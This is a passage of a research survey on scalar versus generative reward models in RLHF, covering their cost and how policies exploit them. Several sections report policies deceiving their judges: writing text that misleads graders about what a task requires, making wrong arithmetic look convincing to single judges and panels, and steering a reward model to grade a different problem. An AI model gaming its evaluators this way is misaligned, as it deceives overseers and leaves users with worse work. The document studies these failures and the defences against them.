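Suppose one reader ranks three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each reader is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A single judge can produce the same cycle if these are its rankings for accuracy, clarity and depth, and it prefers whichever answer in a pair wins on most criteria.

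A Bradley-Terry model trained on these readers' choices would give all three answers the same score, so it would predict a 50% preference for each pair when the true figure is 67%. The Kemeny rule does worse in this case. Three rankings tie for the fewest contradicted votes, so the answer the policy learns to write depends on an arbitrary choice among them. If that answer is A, the policy moves away from C even though two thirds of readers prefer C to A.

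Any single scale loses the fact that none of the three answers is best. A policy that wrote each answer a third of the time would win half its comparisons against any one of them, so none could beat it on average. But when each answer has a fixed score, a mixture cannot score higher than its best member, so training does not favor the mixture.

*SERL* goes further than repairing the ranking by rewarding its judge when the winner of a comparison also stands higher in the overall ranking. This trains the judge not to contradict the ranking, which should help if the contradictions are errors, but would also teach it to suppress a genuine cycle.

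### The cost of a judgment

Producing a scalar score takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a judge may write hundreds. *HelpSteer3-Preference* estimates that a generative reward model needs over 100 times as much computation as a scalar model for a single judgment, and that taking several votes multiplies this further. It describes generative models as much less practical for RLHF and recommends them for small evaluations.

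Liu and colleagues trained three judges from Qwen3-8B on reasoning of different lengths, and measured how well each agreed with the gold-standard judge that had supplied the reasoning (100 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 79.9 with the shortest reasoning, which averaged 43 tokens, 86.0 with the middle length of 200 tokens, and 89.3 with the longest, at 982 tokens. The longest reasoning used almost five times as many tokens as the middle one and raised agreement by 3.3 points.

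The number of judgments depends on the conversion rule. These are the calls needed for one prompt, with one vote per judgment and each pair shown in one order:

| Rule | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score, expected score, or comparison with one reference | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 128 | 512 |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |

Comparing all pairs in a group of m answers takes m(m − 1) / 2 calls, so the number of calls grows with the square of the group size. Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to reduce computation in *RRC*, but comparing each answer with eight anchors saves calls only when the group has more than 17 answers. Their main experiments used groups of eight, for which anchors needed more than twice as many calls as comparing all pairs. The shorter training time with anchors must have some other cause.

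Suppose a training step has 128 prompts with eight answers each. A scalar model scores all 1,024 answers without generating any text. A pointwise judge that writes 982 tokens per answer generates about a million tokens. If a pairwise judge wrote as much for each comparison, comparing every pair of answers to the same prompt would take about 3.5 million tokens, or 28 million with eight votes per comparison.

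*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reduces the number of comparisons with a double-elimination tournament, in which an answer normally drops out after its second defeat. Eight answers then need 14 or 15 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The resulting ranking is less detailed because many pairs are never compared.

Using a judge increases measured training time by much less than a hundredfold, because the policy also takes time to write answers and update its parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter experiments in *RRC*, replacing the scalar model with verdict probabilities lengthened training by 28%, and the slowest method lengthened it by 85%. Eight GPUs ran copies of the judge in parallel, and the judging overlapped with updates to the policy. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight A100 processors each to train the policy, and four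 more to run the reasoning judge. Their 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours. Switching to a pairwise judge made training roughly six times slower on the same hardware, so they ran only a small experiment with it.

### What developers report using

The technical reports found in a search all come from NVIDIA, so they are limited evidence of practice at other companies. They do show one developer changing its approach within a year. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA researchers used only scalar reward models to train a policy. *Nemotron-Cascade*, published in December 2025, reported that RLHF had made its models worse at following checkable instructions. It attributed this partly to a reward model that favoured qualities people like over strict compliance, and suggested a large generative reward model as a future remedy.

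*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the same month, already used one for RLHF. To limit the number of comparisons, its developers arranged the sampled answers in a circle and compared each only with the next, so eight answers need eight comparisons. A win count would be very coarse, since each answer is in just two comparisons. But the judge also gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and each pair a ranking score from 1 to 6, so answers that are never compared directly can still receive different rewards.

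By March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) had returned to comparing all pairs of answers to get a higher-quality training signal. Its judge was a version of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking with HelpSteer3 training, so comparing all pairs in a group of eight answers requires 28 runs of a very large model. The prompts came from HelpSteer3, a collection of Arena conversations and synthetic safety data. The generative model was therefore used for general helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer.

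When *Nemotron 3 Nano* was trained with the judge's reward alone, its answers quickly grew longer. Its developers added a length adjustment that favours shorter answers within each prompt's group of answers. The adjustment averages to zero across the group, so a prompt that needs long answers isn't penalised overall. They also added a bonus for brevity, but only for high-quality answers, so the policy couldn't earn it with short, poor ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* kept both corrections.

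## What happens when a policy is trained against each kind of scorer?

Policies learn to exploit both kinds of scorer. When a policy trains against a scalar reward model, the true quality of its answers typically improves at first and then declines, while the reward keeps rising. Judges that output only a verdict usually fail in much the same way. Policies trained against reasoning judges have earned high ratings from a much stronger judge by deceiving it. A search found no experiment that clearly compares reward hacking against scalar and generative models under equal conditions, so most of the evidence comes from studies of one kind or the other.

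### Letting a large reward model stand in for people

To measure reward hacking, researchers need to know how good the policy's answers are throughout training, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a gold-standard reward model, a scalar model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of them to train smaller scalar models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small model and scored the results with the large one.

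The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started:

gain from picking the best of n answers = d(α − βd)

gain from reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

Here α is how much the first steps of optimisation help, and β is how fast the reward model's errors cancel that help. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from picking the best of n answers peaks at 1 when d = 2, drops to 0.75 at d = 3 and is gone at d = 4. The KL divergence, d², is log n − (n − 1)/n for this method, so choosing from about 22,000 answers (d = 3) would give a worse result than choosing from about 150 (d = 2).

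Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training pairs both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping early.

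Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise. Training a policy to score highly will partly select for answers whose noise happens to be positive, so true quality will rise more slowly than the score. But it will still rise if true quality is normally distributed and the noise is either normally distributed or bounded. The fall therefore suggests that the policy finds answers that the reward model systematically overrates.

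### How much can a fixed set of comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one with two ceilings on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2K)

gain ≤ σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true quality between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second ceiling depends on how many relevant answers the data contain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data can't help a policy do better than the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best of n answers grows only as fast as σ √(2 log n).

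With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the second ceiling is 3.9. A policy with a KL divergence of 2 from the starting policy can gain at most 2, so moving further away could still help. Once the KL divergence passes 7.6, the data are the tighter limit, and more optimisation mostly gives the policy more opportunities to exploit errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter scalar model as the gold standard and scalar models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain each model achieved closely followed √log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy, so they don't show that the rule holds in reinforcement learning.

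The ceilings don't depend on how a scorer uses its training data, so in principle they apply to generative reward models too. But the derivation assumes that all of the scorer's information about quality comes from the comparisons. Pretraining already gives a language model a lot of information about what makes an answer correct, whichever output layer it has.

### Judges with and without reasoning

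Liu and colleagues, whose judges with 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning appeared in the previous section, adapted Gao and colleagues' design to generative judges. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they used these grades to train judges from Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the grade immediately. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its grades. They then had a round of GRPO with the reward

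reward = 1 − (predicted grade − gold grade)² / 81

or −1 for an invalid grade. This second stage mainly taught them to produce well-formed output.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The training prompts were general requests, and gpt-oss-120b graded each policy's answers to 1,000 other prompts during training.

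Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum grade of 9 from their own judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty on KL divergence. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

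Tests on fixed data would not have predicted this difference. After training, all the judges in this table agreed fairly well with gpt-oss-120b on held-out answers (100 is perfect agreement):

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Gold grade late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Collapsed |
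| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, imitates short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, imitates medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the two judges in the next rows |
| 4B, imitates long reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitates long reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The judge in the second row had the best agreement but still led to reward hacking. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but only one produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Reasoning was not enough unless the judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own long reasoning and was large enough. Policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge also got worse under the gold standard.

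### How the policies earned their high grades

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In every one, the policy failed to do what the user asked and instead wrote text that misled judges about what the task required and how well the reply met it. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this kind of answer did not help.

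The deception also worked on judges not used in training. In creative writing, the policy won about 90% of comparisons under GPT-4.1 (see the previous section), which placed it between the much stronger models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. It won only 39.1% on Arena-Hard v2's harder general prompts. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge won 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, again by deception. The policies built on Qwen models did not do as well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the starting model.

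The policies hacked both kinds of judge, but gpt-oss-120b's grades revealed the hacking only with non-reasoning judges. One likely explanation is that a judge trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so answers that fool the judge also fool gpt-oss-120b. The failure of the judges trained by GRPO alone fits this explanation, because they weren't trained on that reasoning. But GPT-4.1 has the same weakness, so it can't be unique to gpt-oss-120b. Some of the slow early rise in the gold grades may have been real improvement, but we can't tell how much from those grades alone.

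None of these judges had a scalar head. The non-reasoning ones were generative models that wrote a grade, which Liu and colleagues converted into an expected score. Like scalar models, they scored answers without written analysis, and they failed as Gao and colleagues' scalar models did. So a scalar model trained on the same grades would plausibly have failed too, but the experiment didn't test one.

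### Results that don't favour reasoning

The advantage of reasoning judges may not extend to other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges and policies that all have 4 billion parameters, and rates the policies by Elo, where a higher number means more wins. A trained judge that gave only its verdict produced a policy with a peak gold rating of 961. The trained reasoning judge's policy peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge stood at 542. Both these results and those of Liu and colleagues show that training can improve a judge for a while without making it safe to optimise against for long, but they differ on whether the judge should reason.

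A judge that writes out its reasoning can also be fooled when the policy can influence what the judge evaluates. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains policies with a generative reward model that checks mathematics solutions step by step. In one kind of failure, the policy's output led the reward model to grade something other than the assigned problem, and the policy earned perfect scores while answering almost nothing on the test correctly.

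In two other cases, the policy exploited the formula that turned verdicts into a reward. When the share of correct steps made up 40% of the reward, the policy split simple operations into many easy steps. When the reward was the number of correct steps divided by the total, with no further penalty, the policy wrote the whole solution as one step and scored 1/1. A better judge would not have fixed either problem. But with a suitable formula, policies trained with the same reward model did better on competition mathematics than policies trained with the correct answers.

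### Training on a judge's opinion when the answers are known

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one, so a policy can't fool this measure of quality. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used it to study *self-play*, in which one model writes answers, judges them, and trains on its own verdicts. For each question, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers and accepted or rejected each one without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained it to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected one. Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low.

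Two rounds of training with the judge's verdicts as the reward raised the share of answers the judge accepted on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions from 0.72 to 0.94, but the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, the judge's acceptance rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by about three points, so rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the rise in acceptance.

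The wrong answers became more convincing after training. A frozen copy of the original 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 65% of them before training and 89% afterwards. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers that fooled the judge were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they got shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain the increase.

Zhou derives a limit on how far the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the truth:

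acceptance rate = accuracy × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

In one run after training, this was roughly 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.92. Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between the judge and the truth, which is largest when the judge accepts everything:

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

If 20% of answers are correct, the gap can reach 0.80. If 90% are correct, it can't exceed 0.10. The results stayed within the limit:

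| Task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K without reasoning | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Variants of GSM8K problems, with reasoning | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The limit follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any scorer that accepts or rejects answers, including a scalar model with a cut-off score. It shows where training could do the most damage, but the damage doesn't always happen. The effect was weaker when Llama-3.1-8B was used in both roles, since it started out accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers. With Gemma-3-12B, the acceptance rate rose in only three of five runs.

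### A panel of judges as the reward

A policy can fool several different judges at once. Zhou had Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B judge the Qwen model's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. In the most favourable of three runs, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers after self-play, up from 44%. The average over the three runs was 65%. The panel played no part in the training, so these errors also fooled models from other families.

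Using the panel itself as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that fooled all three judges from 41% to 73%, and did not improve accuracy. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge that was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

A small example with invented numbers shows why a panel can fail. Suppose that half of all wrong answers look plausible and half don't, and that each of three judges accepts 80% of the plausible ones and 20% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their mistakes had nothing in common, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But they share a weakness for plausible answers:

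plausible: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

implausible: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1%

average: 26%

Before training, the panel's error rate is already twice the rate for independent judges. Training then teaches the policy to write only plausible wrong answers, and the panel's error rate doubles again to 51%. Other ways of combining the verdicts, such as a majority vote, have the same problem as long as every judge responds to plausibility. A panel would help if at least one judge could reject plausible wrong answers using some other criterion.

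All of these panels consisted of LLM judges. Zhou cites earlier work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that panels of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. The tasks and training methods differ too much to conclude that panels work better for scalar models.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's fix is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the policy's answer. When the judge was only told to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. When it had to write down its own final answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well, and with the answer hidden, the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

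This works because a judge that really solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself:

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. The rate under the recompute instruction was 72%, about ten times as high, so the judge must have let the policy's answer influence its supposedly independent solution. When Zhou used verdicts from the hidden-answer method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This method prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

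The repair needs a final answer that a program can match, so it can't be used in this form for a letter or an essay. It also needs a judge that can solve the problem. On a set of programming problems, Zhou let judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared how often they accepted the chosen program with how often it passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

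The GSM8K experiment is a favourable case for the repair because the judge was much better at the problems than the policy. The same model filled both roles, but it solved 93% of the problems as a judge and only about 20% as a policy, because Zhou had stopped the policy from reasoning. Developers usually want a reward for problems near the limit of what the available models can do, and the judge may fail on the same ones as the policy. The repair becomes even less useful if the two also tend to make the same mistakes.

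### Which judges do policies fool most?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether the damage depends on the judge's ability or on how far that ability exceeds the policy's. The study tested 12 policy-judge pairs. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges were eight untrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion. Each judge received a GSM8K problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and output only "Yes" or "No". Wang trained the policies with GRPO, using a rescaled probability of "Yes" as the reward.

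Wang measured each judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge with no ability has an AUC of 0.5. To measure how badly the policy fooled the judge, he calculated how much of the possible rise in its error rate had occurred:

fooled fraction = (error rate late in training − error rate at the start) / (1 − error rate at the start)

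The error rate is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, with the cut-off set so that it initially accepts 80% of correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went from 16% to 47%, which gives (0.47 − 0.16) / 0.84, or 0.37. These are the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the test problems before training:

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start and late | Fooled fraction | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
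|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16%, 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27%, 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28%, 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27%, 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45%, 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43%, 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45%, 99% | 0.98 | 9% |

Policies fooled the better judges less often. Over all 12 pairings, the correlation between AUC and fooled fraction was −0.69. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less often, but judges of about the same size from different families differed a lot. The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

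No pairing raised the policy's average test accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. To test whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with a reward based on correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges may have had more to do with the short training run than with the judges. The sharp falls in the table can still be attributed to the judges.

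Two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance went against the rival view that a policy hacks a judge faster when the judge is only slightly more capable than the policy. In one, the pairing in which the judge had the larger lead reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. But with 12 pairings, Wang can't formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of its lead. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.69 runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and even that is too narrow because the same judges and policies appear in several pairings. Each pairing had only two to four runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking the figures and numbers himself.

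Wang's result seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that agreement on fixed data was a poor guide. The difference may be that Wang compared untrained judges that all worked in the same way, whereas Liu and colleagues' judges differed in how they were trained and whether they reasoned. In the verifier experiments by Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning made a judge both more accurate and easier to exploit. AUC may therefore help a developer choose between untrained judges, but it can't establish that a trained judge is hard to exploit.

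### What can these experiments say about scalar and generative scorers?

The experiments differ both in the scorer and in the measure of true quality:

| Experiment | Scorer that provides the reward | Measure of true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Scalar models | Larger scalar model |
| Aouad and colleagues | Scalar models (selection only) | Larger scalar model |
| Liu and colleagues | Generative judges, with and without reasoning | gpt-oss-120b |
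| Zhou | LLM judges, singly and in panels | Correct answers, or hidden tests for code |
| Wang | LLM judges that output one word | Correct answers |

A model used to measure quality can miss reward hacking that fools both it and the scorer used in training. Liu and colleagues caught such hacking only because they read the answers. Gao and colleagues could have missed it, since their gold standard and reward models had the same design and the same kind of base model. If so, their curves understate how much the policy exploited the scalar models. Zhou and Wang avoid the problem, but only for tasks with known answers, where developers least need a learned scorer.

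Larger scorers held up better in both designs. Gao and colleagues found this for scalar models, Liu and colleagues for non-reasoning judges, and Wang for judges within each family. Wang also cites a 2025 paper by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, who found that the size of a generative reward model mattered more than the size of the policy. However, policies still hacked the largest non-reasoning judges.

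The few experiments that train policies against both designs don't measure reward hacking. *SHE* (2025) trains a model to judge how relevant products are to a shopper's search. Adding a scalar reward model to its GRPO training raised the score from 77.04 to 77.31, and adding a generative one raised it to 77.66. The 0.35-point difference between the two is small, and the final score can't show whether either policy had begun to exploit its reward. In *RRC*, the scalar and generative rewards also produced similar policies until Wang and colleagues changed how they converted verdicts into rewards.

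*GRAM-R²* comes closer, because it tracks a separate scalar model's score during PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. When policies were trained against the competing reward models, that score began to fall early in training while the reward kept rising. The paper reports less of this divergence with its own model, which reasons before giving a verdict. But GRAM-R² was also trained on a large amount of unlabelled data, so its advantage can't be attributed to the reasoning alone. The curves would also have looked just as good if a policy had learned to fool both GRAM-R² and the scalar model.

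A policy trained on a generative reward can also do badly without hacking the reward. *R3* (2025) reports that policies generally did better, and trained more stably, when a generative reward model chose preference pairs for DPO than when it supplied scores for GRPO. The paper attributes the difference to poorly calibrated scores, which give GRPO noisy or biased advantages. To tell this apart from reward hacking, a developer would have to check whether the reward kept rising as quality fell.
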